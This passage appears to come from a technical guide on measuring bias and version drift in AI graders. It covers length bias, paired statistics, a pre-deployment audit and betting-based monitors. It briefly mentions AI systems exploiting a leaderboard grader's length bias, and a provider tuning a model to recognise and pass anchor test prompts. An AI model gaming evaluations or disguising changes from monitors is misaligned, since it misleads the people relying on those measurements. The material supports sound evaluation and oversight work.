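The second point is right, since one line is not enough for a reader who wants a full explanation. The first holds only while nobody is trying to raise the score. AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncontrolled because people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues write that once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit its biases in ways that human biases would probably not have allowed. A person may like a longer answer because it usually says more, and then lose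 patience with one that repeats itself, but a grader that has learned only the link between length and approval will still reward the repetition.

The grading standard determines whether a grader is right to prefer a longer answer. One way to check is to delete the extra words. If the answer loses nothing that counts under the standard, the grader had no good reason to prefer the longer version.

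The standard also determines how an unbiased grader should treat padding. If clarity counts, the correct effect of padding on the score may be slightly negative. *One Bias After Another* requires only that verbosity alone never make a model prefer an incorrect answer. AllenAI-Llama-8B fails this requirement. When the correct answers were made verbose, it preferred the incorrect ones in a further 25% of comparisons.

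## Comparing two grader versions on the same items

A bias measured in one grader may be gone or reversed in its successor. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, for example, but GPT-6.1 Sol penalises it. The share of papers a grader favours accepting can also change sharply between versions. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had two versions of Claude Opus review the same 183 machine-learning conference submissions. Version 4.6 put 62% on the accept side and version 5.5 only 10%. Ninety-five papers moved from accept to reject, and none moved the other way.

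The papers were identical, so the difference is version drift, a change in grading behaviour caused by a change of model, prompt or settings. To measure it, the tester keeps everything except the version the same, grades every item with both versions, and subtracts each item's old grade from its new one.

### What to hold fixed

The settings include any standing instructions the software adds, as well as the temperature. Guo ran the Claude models through a command-line program that adds its own. Replacing those instructions with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's accept share on a smaller sample from 82% to 57%, but changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings. A team that changes its software and its model at the same time can't separate the two effects.

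The code that turns a model's output into a grade also has to stay the same. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports the effects of applying newer grading code to stored records of AI agents' work. On four older files, 77 of 800 verdicts changed, some in each direction, and two models swapped places. In another case the new code only turned fails into passes but still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings on a leaderboard.

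Some grading methods have the model generate part of the test. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studied one in which a model writes exam questions about a search query and then grades passages by how well they answer those questions. The study had the oldest model in each family write the questions and reused them for every later version. A test for length bias should likewise have both versions grade the same padded text.

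Finally, the old version has to be available. During the study in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a provider withdrew one of the 12 graders. Stored grades from the old version still allow a comparison, but its noise can be estimated only if it graded some items more than once.

### Average, order and bias

The tester can check separately whether the average grade moved, whether the ranking of the items changed, and whether the bias for an attribute changed.

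To measure the change in average grade, the tester subtracts each item's old grade from its new one and takes the mean. Kendall's tau is a common measure of how closely the two versions agree on the order of the items. It is the share of item pairs that both versions rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The question about bias needs counterfactual pairs, graded by both versions. For each pair i:

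Dᵢ = (new grade with the attribute − new grade without it) − (old grade with it − old grade without it)

The average of Dᵢ over all pairs, the difference in pair differences, estimates how much the attribute's effect has changed. Suppose two versions grade short and long answers of equal quality:

| | Short | Long | Average | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.05 | 0.1 |
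| New version | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.05 | 0.5 |

The average grade stays at 6.05, so a team tracking only the average would see no change. But the effect of length rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the average Dᵢ is 0.4.

A score shift that applies to every answer cancels out of Dᵢ. The effect of an off-target change also cancels if it is the same in both versions. For example, if padding also makes the answers less clear and both versions deduct 0.2 points for that, Dᵢ is unaffected. But if the new version deducts more than the old one, the difference will look like a change in length bias.

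Each pair gives one value of Dᵢ, so the usual paired tests apply, but Dᵢ contains the noise of four grades instead of two. If the pair differences have a standard deviation of 1 point in each version and are uncorrelated between versions, the variance of Dᵢ is 2. Detecting a change of 0.2 points then takes about 392 pairs, twice as many as detecting an effect of 0.2 points in one version. If the pair differences have a correlation of 0.5 between versions, about 196 pairs are enough.

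Testing each version separately and comparing the p-values is a mistake, because it can make a small, uncertain change look as if the bias has gone. Suppose the effect of length is 0.20 points in the old version and 0.15 in the new one, each with a standard error of 0.09. The first effect is significant (p = 0.03) and the second isn't (p = 0.10), but the change is only 0.05 points, with a standard error of about 0.13 if the errors are unrelated.

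### Studies of a change in one bias

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models screen job applications, a form of pass/fail grading. Each model received the same 24,024 pairs of applications, identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. GPT-4o-mini advanced them 0.61 points less often, and GPT-5.4-mini 0.14 points less often, which was not significantly different from zero.

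Subtracting these gaps gives the differences in pair differences, −2.73 points for the first replacement and +0.47 for the second. Gao and colleagues tested whether each gap differed from zero, but didn't test the changes between models. The first change is far too large to be noise. The second is less certain, because the published range of discordant pairs implies that 0.47 points could be about 1.4 to 3.4 standard errors if the two models' errors are unrelated. The change from a significant bias to a non-significant one therefore doesn't prove that the bias shrank.

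Lukassen and colleagues tested such a change by comparing Qwen3.8-27B with two graders built on it, Perplexity Decider and Clef, which return probabilities instead of text. A false note saying that most people preferred the worse answer raised that answer's share of verdicts by 9 percentage points with Qwen, 26 with Perplexity Decider and 27 with Clef. The difference in pair differences from Qwen is therefore 17 points for Perplexity Decider and 18 for Clef.

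For the significance test, they counted the verdicts the note changed beyond those that changed on regrading. There were 6 per 100 for Qwen, and 26 and 27 for the two newer graders. They then randomly swapped the two graders' answers within each item, thousands of times, and chance alone almost never produced so large a gap (p < 0.001 after correction). On the unedited prompts from the same dataset, both newer graders were slightly more accurate than Qwen (75% against 72%), so a check of accuracy alone would have favoured the replacement. The cause of the difference in changed verdicts is uncertain, because the format of the request changed along with the model and the new graders wrote no explanation.

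Replacing a grader can also reduce one bias and increase another. On the same prompts, swapping the order of the answers changed 21 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for GPT-4o but 3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Padding the better answer changed 4 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-6.1 Sol. In both tests, the two graders' 95% intervals are far apart.

Moving to a cheaper model in the same family can change a grader's bias as much as moving to a newer one. In *Reliability without Validity*, the share of verdicts favoring the first answer was 0.2 percentage points away from 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 points away for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

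An earlier audit of grader replacement, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Only two gains in accuracy between neighbouring models were significant under the exact McNemar test with Holm's correction, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up. No MiniMax release was significantly more accurate than the one before.

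Yang, Hou and Yang also measured bias. Swapping the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Adding a fixed string of padding had an effect of 0.547 on the smallest Qwen and about 0.13 on the MiniMax models. But they report these figures separately for each grader and don't test whether any bias changed from one release to the next.

### Origin, order and resolution

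Zhang and Yang studied the average and the order in more detail. They used open-weight models so that nobody could alter them during the test, and compared Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, Gemma 3 with 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2. The models scored 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Of these, 48 were anchors chosen for checking graders: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 natural. The other 300 formed the pool, and the main comparisons for Qwen and Gemma used 220 of them.

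Zhang and Yang describe a grader's score for a proposal x as

score = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the grader's assessment of the proposal on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, w is the weight of each criterion, b is a general offset, and g converts the total into a score on the scale. A new version can change any of the last three:

| Failure | What changes | What the tester sees | Remedy |
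|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The offset b | Scores shift, but the order stays the same | Calibrate the scores |
| Order | The weights w | Items trade places | Rescore the items or keep the old version |
| Resolution | The conversion g flattens | Most items get the same score | Don't use the new version |

If only the origin changed, a table can convert old scores to new ones. A table can't correct for a change in order. For example, if two proposals both scored 6 under the old version and now score 5 and 8, no table can convert 6 to both. When nearly every proposal gets the same score, the scores contain little information to convert.

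Each of the three replacements resembled a different failure. The shifts in the table are in standard deviations of the scores.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift on anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Average shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Kendall's tau between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
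| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Tied pairs | 18% | 26% | 86% |

Qwen's scores mostly shifted together, while Gemma's mostly changed order. Mistral stopped distinguishing between most proposals, giving 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, so the failure depended on the prompt as well as the model. Every reply contained a valid score, so a check for software errors would have found nothing wrong.

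Selecting 30% of the proposals at random would replace 70% of the old selection on average, so Mistral's 59% is not far from random. With so many ties, the selection depends largely on the tie-breaking rule.

In these studies, newer graders were sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient than older ones. Besides the two lenient shifts, Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of graders on the same student essays and found that the newer model was stricter in three pairs and more lenient in two. The shifts ranged from 133 points lower to 125 points higher on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

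Calibration can correct an average shift. Sunkavalli adjusted each version's scores using 100 essays that people had also scored. On average, this removed the 133-point drop almost exactly, though a single calibration would typically be off by about 7 points. But on two of four sets of English essays, the graders' severity depended on the essay's quality, which one fixed adjustment can't correct.

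Switching to another provider's grader can change the ranking even more. In Zhang and Yang's data, it changed 40% to 77% of the top 30%. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han (2026) had five graders from three providers judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. Kendall's tau between each grader's ranking of the nine chatbots and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

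### Measuring retest noise in both versions

Two versions will give different verdicts on some items through noise alone, and one version may be noisier than the other. Suppose both versions have the same usual verdict on every item, but the old version gives it 99% of the time and the new version 90% of the time, and the tester grades each item once with each version.

| Comparison | Verdicts that differ |
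|---|---|
| Old version with itself | 2.0% |
| Old version with new version | 10.8% |
| New version with itself | 18.0% |

Both versions have the same usual verdict on every item, and the new one is just less consistent. A tester who regraded only with the old version would compare 10.8% with 2.0% and wrongly conclude that the new version favors different answers.

Zhang and Yang therefore had all six models score the pool again. Kendall's tau between two runs of the same version was 0.70 for the old Qwen and 0.68 for the new one, not far above the 0.61 between the two versions. The change was much clearer for Gemma, with retest values of 0.70 and 0.82 against 0.51 between versions.

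The old Mistral was noisy: rescoring the same proposals replaced 38% of those in its top 30%. The version change added 14 percentage points to the two Mistral models' average retest turnover. That implies a total of about 34%, well below the 59% in the main results. The same calculation for Gemma gives 52%, compared with 39% in the main results. The two analyses may use different proposals or break ties differently, so the exact turnover figures are less reliable than the finding that all three rankings changed by more than retest noise.

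Guo's Opus versions are a clearer case. Rerunning either version changed the accept-or-reject decision on only one paper in a sample of 22 to 24. Guo also asked each version for each paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the rank correlation between the two versions' percentiles was 0.73, against 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version. The two versions therefore ranked the papers somewhat differently, but the 44-point drop in the accept share on those papers came mostly from a shift of the whole rating scale. When each version accepted its own top 30%, the two agreed on about 46 of the 56 papers with percentiles from both, compared with 32 when they used their raw ratings.

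Individual grades can change even when the overall score is stable. Yu and colleagues found that, under one of their prompts, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched human relevance grades more often than version 3.1 but got 5.7% of the items wrong that the older version had got right. Overall accuracy hardly moved when they reran the related Gemini Flash models three times, but changes on different items can cancel out, so some of the 5.7% could still be noise.

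Their results also varied with the prompt. On the same passages, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered the share of exact matches from 56% to 36% with one prompt and raised it from 39% to 45% with another.

### Why a shift on anchors may shrink on natural items

Gemma's shift towards strictness was much smaller on the pool than on the anchors. One reason is that the shift depended on proposal quality. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the pool, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third.

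The average of a shift like this depends on the mix of items. On a set with two weak proposals for every strong one, the new version would be 0.39 stricter on average, since (2 × 0.80 − 0.43)/3 = 0.39. With two strong proposals for every weak one, the average shift would be only −0.02. A quarter of Zhang and Yang's anchors were deliberately flawed, and the old Gemma had scored flawed proposals too generously.

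Units may also explain some of the gap. Zhang and Yang divided each shift by the spread of scores in its own set, so the same shift in points looks larger when the spread is small. The old Gemma had a small spread, with every anchor scored between 6 and 8.

Anchors can also understate a shift. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on the pool. With a pass mark of 6, changing the grader version reversed the pass/fail result for 12.5% of proposals in the anchors and 33% in the pool. A constructed set is useful for checking whether a grader can still tell sound work from flawed work, but the size of the shift should be measured on items like those the grader will score.

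### Where a shift comes from

A new version might give different scores just because it has more information about a topic. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving both versions the same packet of facts about each proposal. As a control, they used placebo packets of facts about the same field that gave no useful information about the proposal. The table shows the absolute gap between versions, in standard deviations.

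| Added text | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Relevant facts | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Placebo facts | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The placebo facts narrowed the gap at least as much as the relevant ones, so the small effect probably came from adding any packet of facts, relevant or not. Without the placebo, the drop from 0.32 to 0.24 might have looked like an effect of knowledge.

Across both model families, relevant facts narrowed the gap by 0.06, with an interval that included zero. The exclusion bound rules out an effect of 0.143 or more, but an effect just below that would be almost half of the original gaps. The packets covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found, so better evidence might have narrowed the gap more.

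Another of their tests comes close to measuring a change in a specific bias. They attached a list of defects from a different proposal to sound proposals. The list lowered the old Qwen's scores by 0.95 points and the new Qwen's by 0.30, a difference in pair differences of +0.65. If the errors are unrelated, that is about 2.3 standard errors, which suggests that the new version is less easily misled. The list lowered both Gemma versions' scores by 0.27 points.

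Guo asked whether the newer Opus was finding more faults or judging the same faults more harshly. Guo removed all scores and recommendations from both versions' reviews of 79 papers, then had each version rate both sets of reviews without seeing the papers. The accept share was on average 35 percentage points lower with the newer version's reviews than with the older version's, out of a total gap of 51 points. The drop was also 35 points when GPT-6.1 Sol rated the reviews.

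Rewriting the reviews to keep the technical points but remove the evaluative wording reduced this drop to 24 points. The rewritten reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against 30 of the papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6, so the longer lists were not mainly invented. Changing the instructions about the scale would probably not remove such a difference. When Guo told both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, their accept shares still differed by 79 points on the smaller sample.

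### A 200-call audit

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on anchors before a new grader goes into use. It checks for the three failures in order of severity:

1. Resolution has failed if more than half of the scores have the same value, or if the average scores of sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations.
2. The order has changed if Kendall's tau between the versions is lower than both versions' retest values.
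3. The origin has moved enough to need calibration if more than 10% of the anchors change sides at the pass mark.

They set the thresholds by convention and formalized them after seeing much of the data, so the audit's success on the three original replacements is only weak evidence that it works. They then froze the thresholds for resolution and for the pass mark and applied them to two new pairs, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and a smaller to a larger DeepSeek model. In both cases the audit found resolution intact and recommended calibration. For the GPT pair, calibration reduced disagreement at the pass mark on the pool from 33% to 19%. They didn't test the DeepSeek pair on the pool.

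The check for order may be too sensitive. Qwen fails it because the tau between its versions, 0.61, is below the retest values of 0.68 and 0.70, although Zhang and Yang class its change as mostly one of origin. The GPT pair also fails, with a tau of 0.85 between versions and retest values of 0.89 and 0.92. Following the audit literally would mean rescoring in both cases. Requiring a minimum gap, or putting an interval around the difference, would separate small changes in order from large ones.

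The two checks for resolution also differ in reliability. When Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, the difference between sound and flawed proposals flagged the broken Mistral only 51% of the time. The concentration of scores was a much clearer sign. For graders that still worked, about 24 anchors were enough if they included both sound and flawed proposals. Results near the 10% threshold needed a check on the pool.

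The audit does not test whether the effect of length, tone or any other attribute changed between versions. A tester can add counterfactual pairs, but each pair takes four calls because both versions must grade both texts. Fifty pairs would double the size of the audit and, with the standard deviations assumed earlier, reliably detect only a change of about 0.56 points. Detecting a change of 0.2 points would take 392 pairs, or 1,568 calls.

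## Monitoring a grader that may change without notice

A provider can change the model behind a name without announcing it, so a team that reaches its grader over the internet may not know that there are two versions to compare. Suppose a company grades its chatbot's answers every day on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The chatbot may have become worse, or the grader may have become stricter. If the company mistakes one for the other, it either withdraws a good release or leaves a bad one in use.

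Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes on 189 endpoints (particular models offered by particular providers). Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the prompt "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes, about one per 14 months of tracking an endpoint. None was on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI itself. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, but they can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a flagged change may not affect any grades. Many endpoints also don't return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the reply and works by finding prompts on which even a tiny change in the model can alter the output.

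A dated model name offers only limited protection against unannounced changes. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected the code that OpenAI attaches to each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, 11,600 replies from gpt-4o-2024-08-06 carried 129 different codes, and the most common code appeared on only 10.2% of the replies. The configuration evidently varies, but the codes don't show whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

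### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The paired tests described earlier assume a fixed number of pairs, but a monitor keeps receiving data. If it runs a 5% test after every observation, each test gives noise another chance to cross the threshold, and one crossing is enough for an alarm. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, gives the resulting false-alarm rates for matched pairs with normally distributed differences:

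| Pairs so far, tested after each one | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 19.4% |
| 50 | 32.0% |
| 100 | 37.4% |

Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would have a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The chance is lower when successive tests share most of their data, but it keeps rising and approaches 100% if the testing never stops. Testing less often only partly solves the problem. In a simulation from *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), testing a fair coin five times over 200 tosses raised at least one false alarm in 16.5% of runs.

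A test on a rolling window of recent data can do even worse, because dropping old observations gives noise more fresh chances to trigger a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a 5% z-test on such a window after every new observation, and the test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

A betting test can run continuously without this problem. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and repeatedly bets that the grader has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair and the money doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. The tester can therefore check the total after every bet and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. In the same coin simulation, a betting test raised false alarms only 3.1% of the time. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024)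 warns against discarding results that lower the total, so a team has to count every bet, including those from uneventful weeks.

### From anchors to evidence

Li applies this idea to an anchor set with human labels:

1. Before monitoring starts, the tester sets aside some answers that people have scored. These answers and their labels never change.
2. After every few incoming answers, the current grader scores one anchor drawn at random.
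3. The tester computes the gap between the grade y and the human label h, both on a scale from 0 to 1, as g = (y − h + 1)/2. Perfect agreement gives 0.5, and a harsher grade gives a lower number.
4. The tester compares g with q, the original grader's average gap over all the anchors.
5. Two running totals start at 1. The total for a harsher grader grows by a factor of 1 + λ(q − g), and the total for a more lenient one by 1 + λ(g − q).
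6. The monitor raises an alarm when any total reaches 2R/α. Here R is the number of grading criteria, each with its own two totals, and α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The number λ is the size of the bet. The monitor sets it using only earlier gaps and caps it so that no factor is negative. If the grader hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the average factor is 1 and the bet is fair.

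Here is a short run with one criterion, q = 0.5 and λ fixed at 1. With α = 0.1, the threshold is 20.

| Human label | Current grade | g | Factor for "harsher" | Total for "harsher" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.13 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.54 |
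| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.73 |

The fourth anchor received a grade above its label, so the total for "harsher" fell. Meanwhile, the total for "more lenient" dropped to 0.48. If these six results kept repeating, the total for "harsher" would pass 20 at the 33rd anchor.

Human labels aren't strictly necessary for detecting a change in the grader. They are the same before and after, so they cancel out of any shift in the average gap. Subtracting the original grader's grades from the current ones would reveal the same shift. With the labels, one can also tell whether the changed grader agrees with people more or less than before.

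The bets are exactly fair only if q is exact. Li replayed stored grades, so an unchanged grader gave each anchor the same grade every time. A live grader is noisy, so its average over one pass through the anchors will differ slightly from its long-run average. If the monitor runs for long enough, that small difference could cause a false alarm. Grading every anchor several times at the start reduces the problem.

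### Product or grader

A second monitor tracks the product's quality. In Li's main set-up, a cheap grader scores every incoming answer, and a stronger grader, the one that might change, scores a random 30% of them. This monitor also accumulates evidence by betting, but it bets only on a fall in quality. Both monitors may raise an alarm if the strong grader becomes harsher, but a decline in the product doesn't affect the anchors, because the product doesn't rewrite them.

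Li's rule for assigning the blame depends on which alarm comes first, with an allowance of W incoming answers called the guard window:

- **No drift:** neither monitor raises an alarm.
- **Grader:** the anchors raise an alarm before the product monitor does, or no more than W answers after it. This also applies if the product monitor stays silent.
- **Product:** the product monitor raises an alarm and the anchors don't follow within W answers.

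When both alarms occur within the window, the verdict is "grader" even if the product has also become worse. The team then has to recheck the product with a grader it trusts.

Li tested the monitor on 1,498 chatbot answers from HelpSteer2, which people had rated on five criteria, and on 1,498 summaries from TL;DR, rated on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 answers, and any change in the grader came after the 300th. The grader scored one of 200 anchors after every five answers. Each monitor had an α of 0.1, so the anchors' threshold on HelpSteer2 was 100. The figures for the stricter prompt use a guard window of 300.

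| Test | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New grader version: change detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt: grader blamed | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| No change: false alarms from the anchors | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| No change: false alarms from the rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

The new version replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on any criterion. The stricter prompt instructed Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. This lowered averages by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR, and the larger shift explains why the anchors did better there. In half of the 120 runs, the product became worse at the same time as the grader changed.

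The 60 runs use different random streams but the same version change, so they don't show how well the monitor would detect other changes. Li also reports a 97% detection rate (58 of 60) for the same HelpSteer2 test. That figure seems to exclude alarms raised before the change, in which case two of the 60 detections were false alarms. A conventional change detector that Li tuned on unchanged streams detected the new version in only 8% of runs.

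Li found no case in which the monitor misreported the new grader version as a product problem, but this was an easy test of the rule because the new version was more lenient and the product monitor reacts only to falling scores. The stricter prompt is the better test, and its result depended on the guard window. Shortening the window from 300 answers to 50 reduced the correct verdicts on HelpSteer2 from 110 to 91.

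The number of anchors also matters. When Li artificially lowered the grader's scores by 0.25 on HelpSteer2, the monitor with 200 anchors never attributed the drop to the product. With 50 anchors and one regrading per 20 answers, it did so in 98 of 120 runs, because the product alarm usually went off long before the anchor alarm.

#### Delay and cost

On HelpSteer2, detecting the new version took a median of 498 answers (about 100 regraded anchors), and detecting the stricter prompt took a median of 370 (about 74 anchors).

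The delay could be much longer in a monitor that has run for months than in these tests, where the change came after only 60 regradings. Li's formula for λ appears to use all earlier gaps, so after a long stable period a recent change would barely affect the size of the bets. Restarting the totals every month would help, but with α = 0.1 each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could reach 72%. Dividing α by 12 keeps the yearly chance below 10%, but it raises the threshold from 100 to 1,200, which takes about 50% longer to reach at the same growth rate.

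The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the strong grader score every answer, or up to 71% with the widest guard window on HelpSteer2. The anchors take 240 calls per stream of 1,200 answers, which comes to about $0.37 at Li's prices, excluding the human labels, which would probably cost far more. A version that cost only 21% as much as full strong grading missed most product regressions. Even the main set-up raised no alarm in 17 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs where only the product got worse.

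### The GPT-4o endpoint report

Liu's June 2026 report, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, shows how hard it is to explain a changed result without anchors. Liu studied an agent that learns which of 11 answering styles, such as reasoning step by step, a grader prefers. Liu measured how much earlier training on text tasks changed the mix of styles the agent settled on for visual tasks, using a coefficient that is 0 when the earlier training made no difference.

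With gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the grader, eight runs in May gave coefficients between 0.74 and 1.74, averaging 1.18. Eight runs in June, under the same model name and protocol, all gave exactly 0. Liu concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation.

The update is an inference from the change in results, and the report contains evidence against it. Both sets of requests went through a third-party proxy, which could have changed the model or its settings. On June 27, Liu repeated the experiment through another service and again found average coefficients of about 1. If OpenAI had updated the model, either it had reversed the update by then or the second service had kept the old version.

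The exact zeros are also suspicious. The agent picks styles at random, so even a grader with completely different preferences should leave small differences between runs. A coefficient of exactly 0 would make sense if the agent had learned nothing, for example because the calls failed or the software couldn't read the replies. Liu excluded a different GPT-4o result as a data artifact after it showed zero accuracy and no preference among styles. The June runs may not have failed in the same way, but such a failure is at least as plausible an explanation as an update.

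Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in the same dated model on OpenAI's own service between June and December 2025, but their data end before Liu's experiments. Grading a fixed set of answer pairs in both months and through both services would have shown whether the grader's verdicts had changed, and on which service.

### Shifts that cancel in the average

Li's monitor tracks the average gap, so it can miss a new directional bias. Suppose half the anchors are long and half are short, and a new version of the grader adds 0.1 to the grades of long answers and subtracts 0.1 from those of short ones. The average gap stays the same, so the bets remain fair and the guarantee against false alarms still keeps the chance of ever raising an alarm at or below α. The monitor will therefore usually miss this change, however large the two offsetting shifts are.

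A change in how the grader scores one kind of answer can also be too small to notice in the overall average. If a grader lowers its scores by 0.15 on one of six equally common topics, the average falls by only 0.025. Li acknowledges this weakness and explains that separate monitors for each topic would have fewer anchors and a higher threshold.

Including counterfactual pairs among the anchors would address the first problem, though Li did not test this extension of the design. The grader would score both versions of a pair together, and the tester would rescale the pair difference d (with the attribute minus without it) to u = (d + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. Each time, the tester would multiply the total for a growing effect by 1 + λ(u − u₀) and the total for a shrinking effect by 1 + λ(u₀ − u), where u₀ is the original grader's average u over all the pairs. This turns the one-off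 comparison of pair differences into a continuous test, and Ville's inequality applies as before.

In the example above, suppose the original grader treated long and short answers alike. The average d rises from 0 to 0.2, so u rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With λ = 1 and a difference of exactly 0.2 in every pair, the total grows by 10% with each pair and passes 20 at the 32nd. Real pairs would vary, so reaching 20 would take longer. Each additional attribute needs its own two totals and raises the threshold, just as additional criteria do.

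*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) uses similar bets to test whether a model's outputs differ between two groups of people. The test checks for any difference between the groups rather than a change from an earlier difference, and it doesn't use edited copies of the same input.

The pairs can't replace the ordinary anchors, because a shift that affects both versions equally cancels out of d. Both kinds of anchor can also miss a loss of resolution, because a grader that started giving every answer the same middling score could keep the same average gap and the same average d. The resolution check in Zhang and Yang's audit would detect this loss.

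### Leaked and ageing anchors

Li's anchors came from public datasets, so the developers of a later grader may have trained it on the same answers and human labels. It would then agree with people more closely on the anchors than on new answers. The monitor could therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real change in ordinary grading.

Private anchors avoid this at first, but every regrading sends them to the provider again. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider who recognises test prompts could tune a new configuration to give the old answers to them. A service that stores replies to repeated requests could also hide a change unintentionally by returning an old grade. One precaution is to grade some anchors once at the start and reuse them only to check an alarm or for an occasional audit.

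Old labels can't cause an alarm by themselves, since they cancel out of the shift, but they can make an alarm misleading. If a company changes its policy on medical advice and updates the grader's prompt to match, the grader's scores will move away from the old labels for a good reason. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time under the current standard.

The incoming answers may change too. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how a fixed grader can come to agree less with people because users behave differently or new kinds of cases arrive. Suppose a chatbot that served only English speakers starts answering questions in Polish, and its grader is poor at judging Polish. The English anchors will show no change, because the grader hasn't changed.

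Adding recently labelled answers to the anchor set fixes this, but the tester should regrade the old anchors at the same time. Otherwise, if the grader changed shortly before the new answers were added, the new baseline will include the change and the monitor will not flag it.

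## What each method covers and misses

A test that finds no bias covers only the cases it tried. Its coverage has four parts:

- the attributes it varies, such as length or the author's name
- the items it uses, and the wider population they come from
- the grading conditions, such as the model version, the prompt and the temperature
- the smallest effect it would reliably detect

Take a grader that judged 300 answers with and without an author label and never changed its verdict. If the label flipped 1% of verdicts in general, the chance of no flips in 300 independent pairs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the flip rate is below about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives nearly the same limit.)

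That limit applies only to this label, under these grading conditions, in the population that the 300 answers came from. It is also an average over all questions. If the label flips every verdict on drug doses, and 0.5% of questions are about drug doses, the test still has a 22% chance of finding no flips. The label may also have shifted scores without moving them across the pass mark.

### Six methods compared

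| Method | What it reaches | Grader calls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order swap | Position, for any two answers | 2 per pair | Any bias tied to an answer's content or style |
| Edited pairs | Any listed attribute that an edit can isolate | 2 per item and attribute, or 4 with a paraphrase and a rerun | Unlisted attributes, most combinations |
| Contrast sets | Sensitivity to real differences in quality | 2 per pair, or 4 if style varies too | Kinds of error that nobody wrote into the set |
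| Regression on natural answers | Measurable attributes that vary in ordinary answers | None beyond the ordinary grades | Cannot separate an attribute from the quality that comes with it |
| Anchor monitoring | Changes in the average grade over time | 1 per regraded anchor | Biases present from the start, shifts that cancel out |
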